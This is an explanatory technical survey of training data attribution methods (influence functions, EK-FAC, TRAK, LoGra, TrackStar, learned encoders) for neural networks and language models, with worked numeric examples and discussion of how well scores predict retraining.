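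Using only the final model reduces TracIn to gradient similarity, the inner product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to setting the Hessian to the identity matrix. They also divide by the lengths of the gradients, so that a training example doesn't rank highly just because its gradient is large. Gradient similarity still requires a gradient for every training example, so it avoids only the work of inverting the Hessian. The identity matrix is exact for the earlier example of ten numbers, where the curvature was 1 everywhere, but in a network, where curvature varies greatly between directions, it gives too little weight to the flatter ones.

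Arnoldi iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian to find the directions of strongest curvature. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* projects the gradients onto these directions and discards the rest. This reduces a gradient with millions of entries to a short list of numbers and makes the inversion trivial. However, the influence formula divides by curvature, so the discarded low-curvature directions can contribute the most to the influence score.

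In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how much these weak directions matter in two small image classifiers. They kept only directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.00001. Scores that used only the strongest directions were noticeably worse at predicting the results of retraining. The experiment used EK-FAC's directions instead of Arnoldi's, but it suggests that any method that discards weak directions loses useful information.

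DataInf is designed for low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes a layer's original parameters and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, a layer has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. DataInf inverts a damped matrix for each training example and then averages the inverses, whereas the influence formula averages first and inverts once. Each example's matrix has a simple inverse, so DataInf doesn't need to iterate or store a large matrix. However, changing the order changes the result. If two examples have curvatures of 0 and 1 and the damping is 0.1, averaging first gives 1/0.6, or about 1.7, while inverting first gives the average of 10 and 0.91, or about 5.5.

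*Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead applies EK-FAC to larger blocks. Its method, LinFAC, treats a sublayer made up of several linear layers as a single linear layer, so it needs only the sublayer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For an MLP that expands 4,096 numbers to 16,384 and then reduces them to 4,096 again, K-FAC's matrices for the two linear layers have about 570 million entries in total, while LinFAC's have 33.6 million. LinFAC also sums over the tokens of a sequence before computing these matrices, to account for dependence between tokens.

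LinFAC treats an MLP as a single linear layer, although a real MLP applies a nonlinear function between its linear layers. Zhang and colleagues compared LinFAC with EK-FAC on finding unsafe examples that they had mixed into safe fine-tuning data. LinFAC was much faster and found them about as accurately as EK-FAC, or more accurately. This is evidence that LinFAC's ranking is useful for that task, but not that LinFAC estimates the inverse Hessian more accurately.

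### Sampling instead of inverting

The Bayesian influence function does away with the inverse altogether. It samples many slightly altered versions of the model and records the loss on the training example and on the query for each version. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the training example is helpful to the query. If one tends to rise when the other falls, it is harmful. The score is the negative covariance of the two losses:

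I(z, q) = −Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

In the example of ten numbers, the best fit is 3, and the appropriate samples have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.1. For the query at 0, the score of the 12 is 2.695. The ordinary formula gives 27/10 = 2.7 for the effect of adding one more copy of the 12. The two values differ slightly because the ordinary formula leaves out the curvature of the query's loss and the 12's loss.

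*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) adapted this idea to large networks. The sampler starts from the trained model and takes noisy training steps, while a penalty pulls it back towards the starting point. The method works on any kind of layer, whereas standard EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional ones.

The accuracy test was the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, a model is retrained on many random subsets of the data, and the influence scores of the examples in each subset are added up. The score is the correlation between these sums and the query's actual loss after retraining. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the Bayesian method matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error for larger datasets and did slightly better for smaller ones. Both did better than gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five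 times as fast as the Bayesian method.

The order reversed for larger language models. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences for 18 queries on the Pythia family of models. On the largest, the Bayesian method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC, which had to build its approximation first. They compared only computation at that size because retraining the model to check accuracy was too computationally demanding. On Pythia-14M, which is small enough to retrain, the Bayesian scores were less accurate than EK-FAC's. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling for language models.

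The speed advantage also depends on the small number of training sequences, because every sampled version of the model has to process all of them. With 2,000 samples, scanning 10 million sequences would take 20 billion forward passes, while EK-FAC needs one gradient per sequence if several queries share the scan. The Bayesian method is therefore better suited to studying a small set of examples closely, especially because it can score every pair of tokens at once.

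### Does better curvature give better scores?

A closer approximation to the Hessian does not necessarily predict the effects of retraining better, because the influence formula depends on assumptions that neural networks violate. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks that classified 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits and were small enough for the exact Hessian to be computed. They retrained about 5,000 models for each setting.

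The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix generally had the highest linear datamodelling scores. After them came the Gauss-Newton matrix without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, and then K-FAC. Hong and colleagues also measured how much each simplification contributed to the total loss of accuracy between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. They compared this with its share of the numerical error, which they measured by applying the approximate inverse to a vector and checking whether the exact Hessian restored the original. The table gives both shares, in per cent, for an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data:

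| Simplification | Numerical error, 10 passes | Lost accuracy, 10 passes | Numerical error, 1,000 passes | Lost accuracy, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 6.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Using EK-FAC's directions | 29.6 | −2.3 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60.2 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

The simplification with the largest numerical error can differ from the one that most reduces accuracy. After 10 passes, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix causes less than 4 per cent of the error but over 70 per cent of the lost accuracy. This replacement drops the second term of the curvature, which is still large at that stage and seems to contain useful information. After 1,000 passes, the replacement hardly matters, and the largest loss of accuracy comes from ignoring curvature between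 layers. EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction doesn't avoid this loss, but it does avoid the last one in the table.

The exact percentages are uncertain, particularly early in training, when results vary most between runs. Hong and colleagues discarded directions with almost no curvature instead of using damping. They did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and they warn that the methods may rank differently in larger models.

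Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by combining EK-FAC with the iterative estimate. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and uses EK-FAC's curvature to scale each direction separately at every iteration, whereas LiSSA uses a single scaling factor. Suppose the true curvature in one direction is 0.01, but EK-FAC estimates it at 0.008. For a gradient of 1, the correct answer is 100 and EK-FAC's is 125. With a full step each time, ASTRA's next three estimates are 93.8, 101.6 and 99.6, the last of which is within 1 per cent of the correct answer. Unlike EK-FAC alone, ASTRA can converge to the damped inverse of the full Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the curvature between layers.

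In practice, ASTRA took smaller steps and usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. Wang and colleagues tested it on small regression and image models and on GPT-2, an early language model. For GPT-2 alone, they fine-tuned 1,000 models to measure the effect of changing the training data. ASTRA predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC in almost every setting, with linear datamodelling scores of around 0.5 in many of them. The largest gain was on an image classifier with convolutional layers, which require extra assumptions in EK-FAC. With influence scores averaged over several separately trained models, ASTRA scored 0.6 on this classifier and EK-FAC scored 0.25.

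These results help explain why LiSSA does worse than plain gradient similarity in some published comparisons. Stopping LiSSA after J iterations has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ), where α is its scaling factor. With a curvature of 0.01, no scaling and four terms of the series, this approximation gives 1/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 3.8, which is close to the 3.94 in the earlier example and far below the correct answer of 100. Stopping early therefore suppresses the low-curvature directions that Wang and colleagues found important.

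ASTRA's extra iterations have to run for each query, but they add little to the total time when the program also has to compute a gradient for every training example.

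## How can a huge training set be ranked without a full gradient for every example?

EK-FAC makes the inverse Hessian practical to use, but the scan still requires a gradient for every training example and must be repeated for each new batch of queries. Saving the gradients would avoid this repetition, but full gradients take up too much space. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a million would take up 14 petabytes. If each gradient is compressed to 4,096 numbers, a million take up about 8 gigabytes. Gradients can be compressed this way because an influence score depends on their inner products, which much shorter lists of numbers can roughly preserve.

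### Random projection

The program compresses a gradient by multiplying each entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random, and adding the results to get one number. It repeats this with k different sets of signs to get k numbers, using the same k sets for every example.

Suppose two gradients are (3, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 6 − 1 = 5. If we add each gradient's entries with two plus signs, the sums are 4 and 1, and their product is 4. With a plus and a minus, the sums are 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The other two choices of signs give the same products, so the average product is 5, equal to the inner product.

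The same happens with billions of entries. The product of two sums contains the true inner product, because each sign times itself is 1, plus cross terms between different entries. The cross terms are positive as often as negative, so they shrink when the program averages over many sets of signs. With k sets of signs, the typical error for two gradients of length 1 is about 1/√k, however many parameters the model has. For k = 4,096, that is about 0.016. Many programs use random weights drawn from a bell curve instead of signs, with much the same result.

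Such an error hardly affects the score of a training example closely related to the query, but it can change which examples come first in a long ranking. Among a million unrelated examples, the largest chance similarity would be nearly 0.08 if gradients were compressed to 4,096 numbers, and about 0.02 with 65,536. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared rankings from full and compressed gradients on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. For single queries, the rank correlation was 0.955 with 8,192 numbers and 0.974 with 65,536. The comparison used gradients from low-rank fine-tuning, which are shorter even before compression, and left out the inverse Hessian.

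Compression also makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. The matrix computed from the compressed gradients is k × k, so it has about 17 million entries when k = 4,096. However, the 1/√k error applies to plain inner products, while the final scores also use the inverse of this matrix. The inverse magnifies directions of weak curvature, along with any errors in them, so only experiments can show how accurate the scores are.

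### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built a complete method on random projection. They wanted to match datamodels, an accurate but slow method that trains thousands of models on random parts of the data and fits scores to the results. TRAK has five steps:

1. Treat the model's output as linear in the parameters near their trained values. For a classifier, the output is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label.
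2. Compute the gradient of this output for each training example z and compress it to a list φ(z) of k numbers.
3. Add up φ(z)φ(z)ᵀ over the training set to get a matrix M, and compute the score φ(q)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − p_z) for a query q.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random part of the training set, and combine the results by averaging.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

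Because of the factor 1 − p_z, examples that the model already fits well have almost no influence. The third step is the influence formula with a Gauss-Newton matrix and the opposite sign, so high TRAK scores mark helpful examples. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently, and the fourth step reduces the effect of this randomness.

On image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT-base, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels and was 100 to 1,000 times as fast. The largest language model in the study had 300 million parameters. Training several copies is reasonable at that size, but not for a model that is expensive to train even once.

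The projection is another obstacle because it needs a random weight for every combination of a parameter and an output number. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculated in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that the weights would take up about 128 terabytes for 8 billion parameters and 4,096 output numbers. Multiplying by the weights also takes more work than computing the gradient. Park and colleagues wrote optimised code for this step, but Choe and colleagues still ran out of memory when they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters.

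### LoGra

LoGra, which Choe and colleagues developed instead, never forms the full gradient. A linear layer's gradient for one token is the product of two short lists, the layer's inputs and its output gradients, and LoGra uses this fact as K-FAC does. It compresses each list separately and then multiplies the results.

The layer in the earlier example had inputs (1, 2) and output gradients (3, −1), so its four parameters had gradients 3, 6, −1 and −2. Adding the inputs with two plus signs gives 1 + 2 = 3. Adding the output gradients with a plus and a minus sign gives 3 − (−1) = 4. The product of the two sums is 12. Compressing the full gradient also gives 3 + 6 + 1 + 2 = 12 if each parameter's sign is the product of the signs used for its input and its output gradient.

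For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoGra could reduce each list to 64 numbers and multiply every pair, which again gives 4,096 numbers. For a passage of text, it does this for every token and adds up the products. The random weights take up 2 megabytes at four bytes each, compared with 275 gigabytes for an ordinary projection of the same layer. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* had described an equivalent two-sided projection in 2020.

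LoGra's shortcut makes some errors larger than they would be with an ordinary projection. If two tokens have identical inputs but unrelated output gradients, the true inner product of their gradients is zero. For gradients of length 1, the typical error is 1/64 with an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers but about 1/8 with LoGra, because the error averages out over only the 64 numbers from the output gradients. Adding up many tokens and layers reduces the problem.

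LoGra can use K-FAC's directions of strongest curvature instead of random weights. Choe and colleagues argue that this should lose little, because damping already suppresses the weaker directions. These directions worked better than random weights on two small image tasks but worse on GPT-2, so they used random weights for larger models. In later experiments by Wang and colleagues, discarding weak directions made the scores less accurate, which is a further reason for caution. LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in tests small enough for retraining.

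Choe and colleagues then applied both methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a billion tokens of web text. They measured how many pairs of a training sequence and a query one graphics processor could score:

| Method | Training sequences per batch | Queries per batch | Pairs per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 4 | 12.2 | 75 GB |
| LoGra | 256 | 4 | 1,600 | 14 GB |
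| LoGra | 256 | 256 | 79,004 | 15 GB |

The headline 6,500-fold speedup compares the first and last rows. With four queries at a time, LoGra is about 130 times as fast. The remaining factor of about 50 comes from scoring 256 queries against each batch of stored gradients while the next batch loads from disk.

These rates leave out the time to compute the compressed gradients, which is about 59 hours for a billion tokens at the reported 4,696 tokens per second. Scoring 256 queries then takes less than two hours, compared with 11,300 hours for EK-FAC. With the gradient computation included, LoGra is about 185 times as fast for the first 256 queries, not counting EK-FAC's own preparation, and only later queries get the full speedup.

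LoGra saves this time by storing compressed gradients on disk. They took up 3.5 terabytes, or roughly 1.8 megabytes for every 500 tokens, which is far more than the 8 kilobytes per example in the opening calculation but still about 9,000 times smaller than a full gradient. Storage, not computation, limited the experiment to a billion tokens. However, at the prices Choe and colleagues give, storing the gradients costs only about 10 cents an hour, while 11,300 processor hours cost about $45,000.

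### TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied compressed gradients to an entire pre-training set. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens, and compared every passage with every query. Their method, TrackStar, processes training passages and queries in the same way:

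1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. For a query, count only the loss on the answer, not on the prompt.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, √V.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a two-sided projection like LoGra's.
4. Multiply by R^(−½), where R is a curvature matrix built from compressed gradients.
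5. Divide by the length of the result, so that every list has length 1.

The score is the inner product of the two lists, and a high score marks a helpful passage.

The second step stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score. V, the second moment, is the average squared gradient, which the training program already estimates to set the size of its updates. TRAK applies its curvature correction only after compression, when every number is a mixture of all the parameters.

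The fourth step also deals with queries that share a format. Many of Chang and colleagues' queries complete a sentence such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and passages that imitated this wording ranked highly regardless of the fact in question. They therefore built R from both training and query gradients:

R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train

Directions shared by many queries then get less weight. They chose λ so that this affected only about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. The full C4 search needed a high λ, 0.99, to offset the large gradients of C4's long passages. Because R includes the query gradients, a passage's score for one query depends on the other queries in the set. R must be recomputed for a new kind of query, but the compressed gradients can be reused.

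The last step, dividing by length, limits the effect of large gradients, as in the gradient similarity of Sindlinger and colleagues, but it also discards information. In the example of ten numbers, the 12 had a score of 27 and each 2 had a score of −3. After the division, the scores are 1 and −1, so the 12 no longer stands out. Mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, so a developer looking for them may lose a useful clue. However, Chang and colleagues' own version of TRAK, which lacked this step, did very poorly when they used it to search 19.6 million sentences for facts. They attribute the result largely to the missing step and to the version's choice of output.

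At two bytes per number, TrackStar's compressed gradients for C4 would take about 48 terabytes, compared with nearly 6 exabytes for full gradients. Computing them still requires a pass over the whole corpus, which takes about as much computation as one round of training. Chang and colleagues trained their model for two rounds, so building the index adds at least half as much computation as pre-training. That may be acceptable for a developer who expects thousands of queries, but not for one who wants to trace a single error.

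### Fewer texts, shared scans and fewer layers

For a single error, it often takes less computation to discard most of the training set before computing any gradients. FastIF does this with nearest-neighbour search on the model's representations. Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, which, like BM25, scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words. TF-IDF needs no neural network, so it is fast even on very large collections. Choe and colleagues warn that it can miss influential text that has a related meaning but few words in common with the query. A ranking of the texts that remain can't be used to test whether influence depends on shared words, because the filter has already removed most of the texts that share few words with the query.

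Query batching avoids that bias. The program first prepares many queries, then computes each training gradient once, compares it with every query and discards it. The queries have to fit in memory together, so Grosse and colleagues approximate each layer's query gradient as the product of two thin matrices. With a rank of 32, a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs needs 262,144 numbers per query instead of 16.8 million. Batching requires no disk space for training gradients, but a query that arrives after the scan of the training set has to wait for the next scan.

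A third way to reduce computation is to use gradients from only some of the layers. It is not obvious which layers to choose, but a 2022 study by Yeh and colleagues recommended the word embeddings at the start of the network. They argued that in other layers the gradients of different training examples largely cancel out during training, so large gradients there are weak evidence of what the model learned.

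Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned the models, and scored the training examples separately with each group of layers. They then removed the 30 per cent with the worst scores and retrained. The amount of cancellation had little or no correlation with the retrained model's accuracy. Early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results, and the final classification layer gave the worst. On Mistral 7B, the gap between the best and worst layers was 10 to 15 per cent.

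There were exceptions. Later layers worked best for RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model, and on Llama-3.2 1B no choice of layers beat removing examples at random. The ranking of the layers also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined scores across queries. When they replaced averaging with a voting scheme, one method using Mistral's classification layer rose from 12th place to joint first. The evidence therefore gives more reason to reject a universal rule than to adopt a new one. Most of it comes from artificial label errors in language-understanding datasets, although Vitel and Chhabra report that their findings also held on text-generation datasets.

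Using 8 of a model's 32 layers cuts storage to about a quarter, but it saves less computation because reaching a middle layer still requires passing gradients back through every layer above it. Choe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a subset of layers did not capture an example's overall influence.

### Learning to predict influence from text

A different approach is to train an encoder, a network with far fewer parameters than the language model, to predict influence from the text alone. The encoder turns each text into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and the inner product of two embeddings serves as the influence score. The encoder must still read every training example, but it computes no gradients once it has been trained.

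Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained their encoder, AirRep, on the results of training runs. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter model 10,000 times, each time on a different set of 1,000 examples, and recorded its loss on held-out texts. They then trained AirRep to predict which of two training sets would give the lower loss on a given text. To score a set, AirRep takes a weighted average of its examples' embeddings, with more weight on examples whose scores for that text are strongly positive or strongly negative.

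Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four datasets that they had kept out of its training. The table gives linear datamodelling scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | AirRep | LoGra | Encoder before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Tulu | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

AirRep was about 80 times as fast as LoGra and stored 384 numbers per example instead of 18,432. Its mean score was also higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.18, but almost all of that gain came from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. Much of the gain also depended on weighting the embeddings, since AirRep's mean score falls to 0.20 with a plain average. The weighting helps to predict the effect of a whole training set, but a ranking of single examples doesn't use it directly.

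Generating the training data and training AirRep's encoder took about 25 hours on eight processors. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that needed less compute and roughly matched a more heavily compressed LoGra. Counting its training time, this version became faster than that LoGra after about 475,000 examples. One trained encoder also worked for models with up to 7 billion parameters. But AirRep uses only the text as input, so it gives the same ranking for every model and can't explain why one model makes an error that another model trained on the same data avoids. Sun and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning data.

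Influcoder, from Kachler and colleagues, learns from gradients instead of training runs. They computed compressed gradients for 3,000 training examples and 1,500 queries on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained an encoder with 68 million parameters on the gradient similarities of the resulting 4.5 million pairs. Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra on Qwen3-4B and 18 times as fast on a smaller model from the same family. Including training time, its total time on the smaller model fell below LoGra's after 25,000 examples.

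In a search for 66 toxic examples among about 10,000, Influcoder scored 0.646 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect. LESS, a gradient method, scored 0.659, and the untrained encoder scored 0.544. Influcoder took about six minutes, including training, and LESS took 80 minutes.

Influcoder approximates gradient similarity without a curvature correction, so it also reproduces that method's errors. It is also much less accurate on unfamiliar data. In a test with another language model, Kachler and colleagues trained Influcoder on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. Its rank correlation with the gradient scores was 0.60 on Dolly but only 0.06 on general web text. The 0.60 is for scores averaged over all queries, which are easier to predict than the ranking for a single query. A developer would need to check the encoder against real gradients on a sample of any new dataset.

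### Software and a comparison

Choe and colleagues released LogIX, a library that adds influence scoring to existing training code with a few lines of code. It records each layer's inputs and gradients as the program runs and works with common tools for training large models. Sun and colleagues used it to run LoGra and two other gradient methods for their comparison. Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, builds searchable collections of compressed gradients and focuses on TrackStar. Park and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Kachler and colleagues have also published their code.

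| Method | Once | Per training example | Per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastIF | Search index of representations | One representation | LiSSA, then full gradients for the candidates |
| EK-FAC | Curvature approximation | Nothing stored | One inverse-Hessian-vector product, then a scan that several queries can share |
| TRAK | Several trained models, with a small matrix to invert for each | One compressed gradient per model | One compressed gradient per model, then inner products |
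| LoGra | Small curvature matrices | One compressed gradient | One compressed gradient, then inner products |
| TrackStar | Second moments, and a curvature matrix for each kind of query | One compressed gradient of length 1 | One compressed gradient of length 1, then inner products |
| AirRep | 10,000 short fine-tuning runs and an encoder | One embedding | One embedding, then inner products |
| Influcoder | A few thousand gradients and an encoder | One embedding | One embedding, then inner products |

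## How well do fast scores predict the effect of retraining?

A developer who deletes the most harmful examples and retrains hopes the new model will do better on the query. Three kinds of error can make the scores predict the result poorly, and the approximations described so far affect only one of them.

Approximation error is the difference between a fast score and the exact influence formula. Stopping LiSSA early, assuming independence in EK-FAC and compressing gradients all add to it. Formula error is the difference between the exact formula and the average result of retraining, and it would remain even with an exact inverse of the full Hessian. Training noise is the difference between one retraining run and another on the same data. It arises because a network usually starts from random parameters and processes examples in random order. FastIF's correlation of 0.998 reflects only approximation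 error, while its retraining check was affected by all three.

Noise limits how well any method can predict a single run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction P into two terms. Y is the query's loss after one retraining run, and E is the average over runs:

E[(P − Y)²] = (P − E[Y])² + E[(Y − E[Y])²]

A better method can reduce (P − E[Y])² but not the other term, which is the variance between runs. Suppose removing an example raises the loss by 0.01 on average, but the loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.1. The losses of one run with the example and one run without it would typically differ by about 0.14 from noise alone. It would take 800 runs of each kind to average this noise down to 0.005, half the size of the effect.

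### Removing one example, a chosen group or a random subset

Leave-one-out retraining is the obvious test, because the formula estimates the effect of removing one example and retraining. But removing a single example among hundreds of thousands has a tiny effect, which noise easily hides.

Removing a group of top-ranked examples has a larger effect and tests the part of the ranking that a developer reads. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 test examples that a model classifies correctly. For each one, the researchers remove the most helpful training examples and check whether the retrained models misclassify the test example on average. Each test example needs its own retraining runs, which limits how many a researcher can test. Some experiments from 2026, covered later, rewrite the selected data instead of removing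 it.

The linear datamodelling score avoids this by removing data at random, so the same retrained models can be used for every query. To reduce training noise, Bae, Lin and colleagues average the query's loss over several runs on each subset before computing its Spearman correlation with the summed influence scores. They train 5 to 100 times on each of 100 subsets, for a total of 500 to 10,000 runs.

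A model that predicts the mean of its training data shows how the calculation works. Let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a mean of 4, and let the query be 5. The loss is half the squared error, as before. The query's gradient is 4 − 5 = −1 and the Hessian is 1, so the score of an example z is 4 − z. The four scores are 3, 2, 1 and −6. There are six subsets of two numbers:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Mean after refitting | Loss on the query | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
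|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | −5 | 6.5 | 1.125 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 10 | −4 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 10 | −3 | 5.5 | 0.125 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.125 | 6 | 6 |

Two subsets are out of place by two ranks each, so the squared differences add up to 8. For six subsets, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 · 8/(6 · 35), or about 0.77. The inverse Hessian is exact here and refitting has no randomness, so the whole shortfall from 1 is formula error. The scores use a linear approximation at the current mean of 4, which predicts that a higher mean always lowers the loss, but the loss rises again once the mean passes 5.

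The score depends only on the order of the subsets, so doubling every influence score would not change it. Each sum also covers a large part of the training set. A method can therefore do well on this test and still misplace some of the few examples at the top of its ranking.

### From logistic regression to deep networks

Early evidence suggested that influence functions could rank the effects of removing groups of examples well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested logistic regression. Its loss is convex and they penalized large parameters, so retraining always leads to the same minimum, without training noise. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. To make the test hard, they included groups of similar examples and groups whose members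 all had a large influence on the same query. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate and usually too small. Removing a group also removes its share of the curvature, but the formula keeps the old Hessian. For a model that predicts a mean, removing a quarter of the data leaves three quarters of the curvature, so the mean moves 1.33 times as far as predicted. The error can be far larger for a cluster that supplies most of the curvature in some direction. Each member of the cluster gets a small score because the model changes little while the other members remain in the data. Koh and colleagues also constructed datasets in which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs, so even a convex loss does not guarantee a good ranking.

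Results for deep networks were worse. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared scores with leave-one-out retraining and often found poor agreement. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), the agreement depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large parameters, the method for estimating the inverse-Hessian-vector product, and the query.

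### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues looked for the cause by turning leave-one-out retraining into an influence score one change at a time:

1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones.
2. Add a penalty on the distance from the trained parameters, which has the same effect as damping.
3. Replace the training labels with the model's own predictions, so that the model does not simply continue its unfinished training.
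4. Replace the network's outputs and the losses with their local approximations, which gives the influence formula.
5. Compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product approximately with LiSSA.

After step 3, the result is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a model with trained parameters θₛ and outputs f(xᵢ, θ), it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

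D is a Bregman divergence, which is zero when the new output equals the old one and grows as they move apart. For half squared error, it is half the squared difference between the outputs. Setting ε = 1/n removes the example z. The PBRF describes how the model would change if it were trained to forget z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their original values.

The earlier example of nine 2s and a 12 shows how this differs from retraining. Suppose training stopped at 2.5, before reaching the mean of 3. Retraining fully without the 12 gives 2, a change of −0.5. This change combines +0.5 from finishing the training and −1 from removing the 12. The PBRF without damping replaces all ten training values with the model's output of 2.5 and subtracts the loss on the 12, which puts the minimum at about 1.44, a change of −1.06. The influence formula gives 0.1 × (2.5 − 12)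 = −0.95, which is close to the PBRF and nearly twice the change from retraining.

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The first three changes in the list accounted for most of the gap between retraining and influence scores, in tasks from regression to a small language model. For most networks, the local approximations and LiSSA contributed at least ten times less. The table shows the Spearman correlation of the influence scores with three measures of the effect on test loss, for networks that classify handwritten digits:

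| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, each correlation is a rough estimate, but the contrast between the first and last columns is clear. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence scores accurately estimate a different quantity from the one researchers had assumed. They argue that this is enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less reassuring for a developer who plans to delete data and retrain from scratch. For the same reason, the agreement that Grosse and colleagues found between EK-FAC and a response function of this kind does not establish how retraining would change a language model.

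### Why predictions fade as training continues

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) give a different account that does not require convexity in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They examined five assumptions behind influence methods and found ways to relax four. The fifth is that a small change in an example's weight produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters.

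Two training runs that differ slightly in the weight of one example can move further apart at every step. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most

C ε s (1 + exp(2As))

where ε is the change in weight, s is the sum of the step sizes so far, and C and A limit how strongly the gradients respond to changes in the weight and the parameters. A bound of this kind can be far too pessimistic, but the measured distance also grew exponentially. To see how quickly that matters, suppose a difference grows by 1 per cent per step. It is 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps and about 21,000 times after 1,000, when a straight-line approximation is unlikely to hold.

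They tested the consequences on BERT, fine-tuned to classify text, and on a ResNet image classifier. Starting from a saved model, they lowered the weight of one training example, continued training and compared the changes in test loss with the influence scores. They kept the order of the examples fixed, which removes most of the training noise. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.

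Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of a limited amount of further training, but not of retraining from scratch. This favours using the rankings to choose examples for correcting an existing model with a short run of further training.

### Poor results on language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares DataInf, LiSSA and plain gradient similarity with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them match its representation of the query. The tests used low-rank fine-tuning on two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral.

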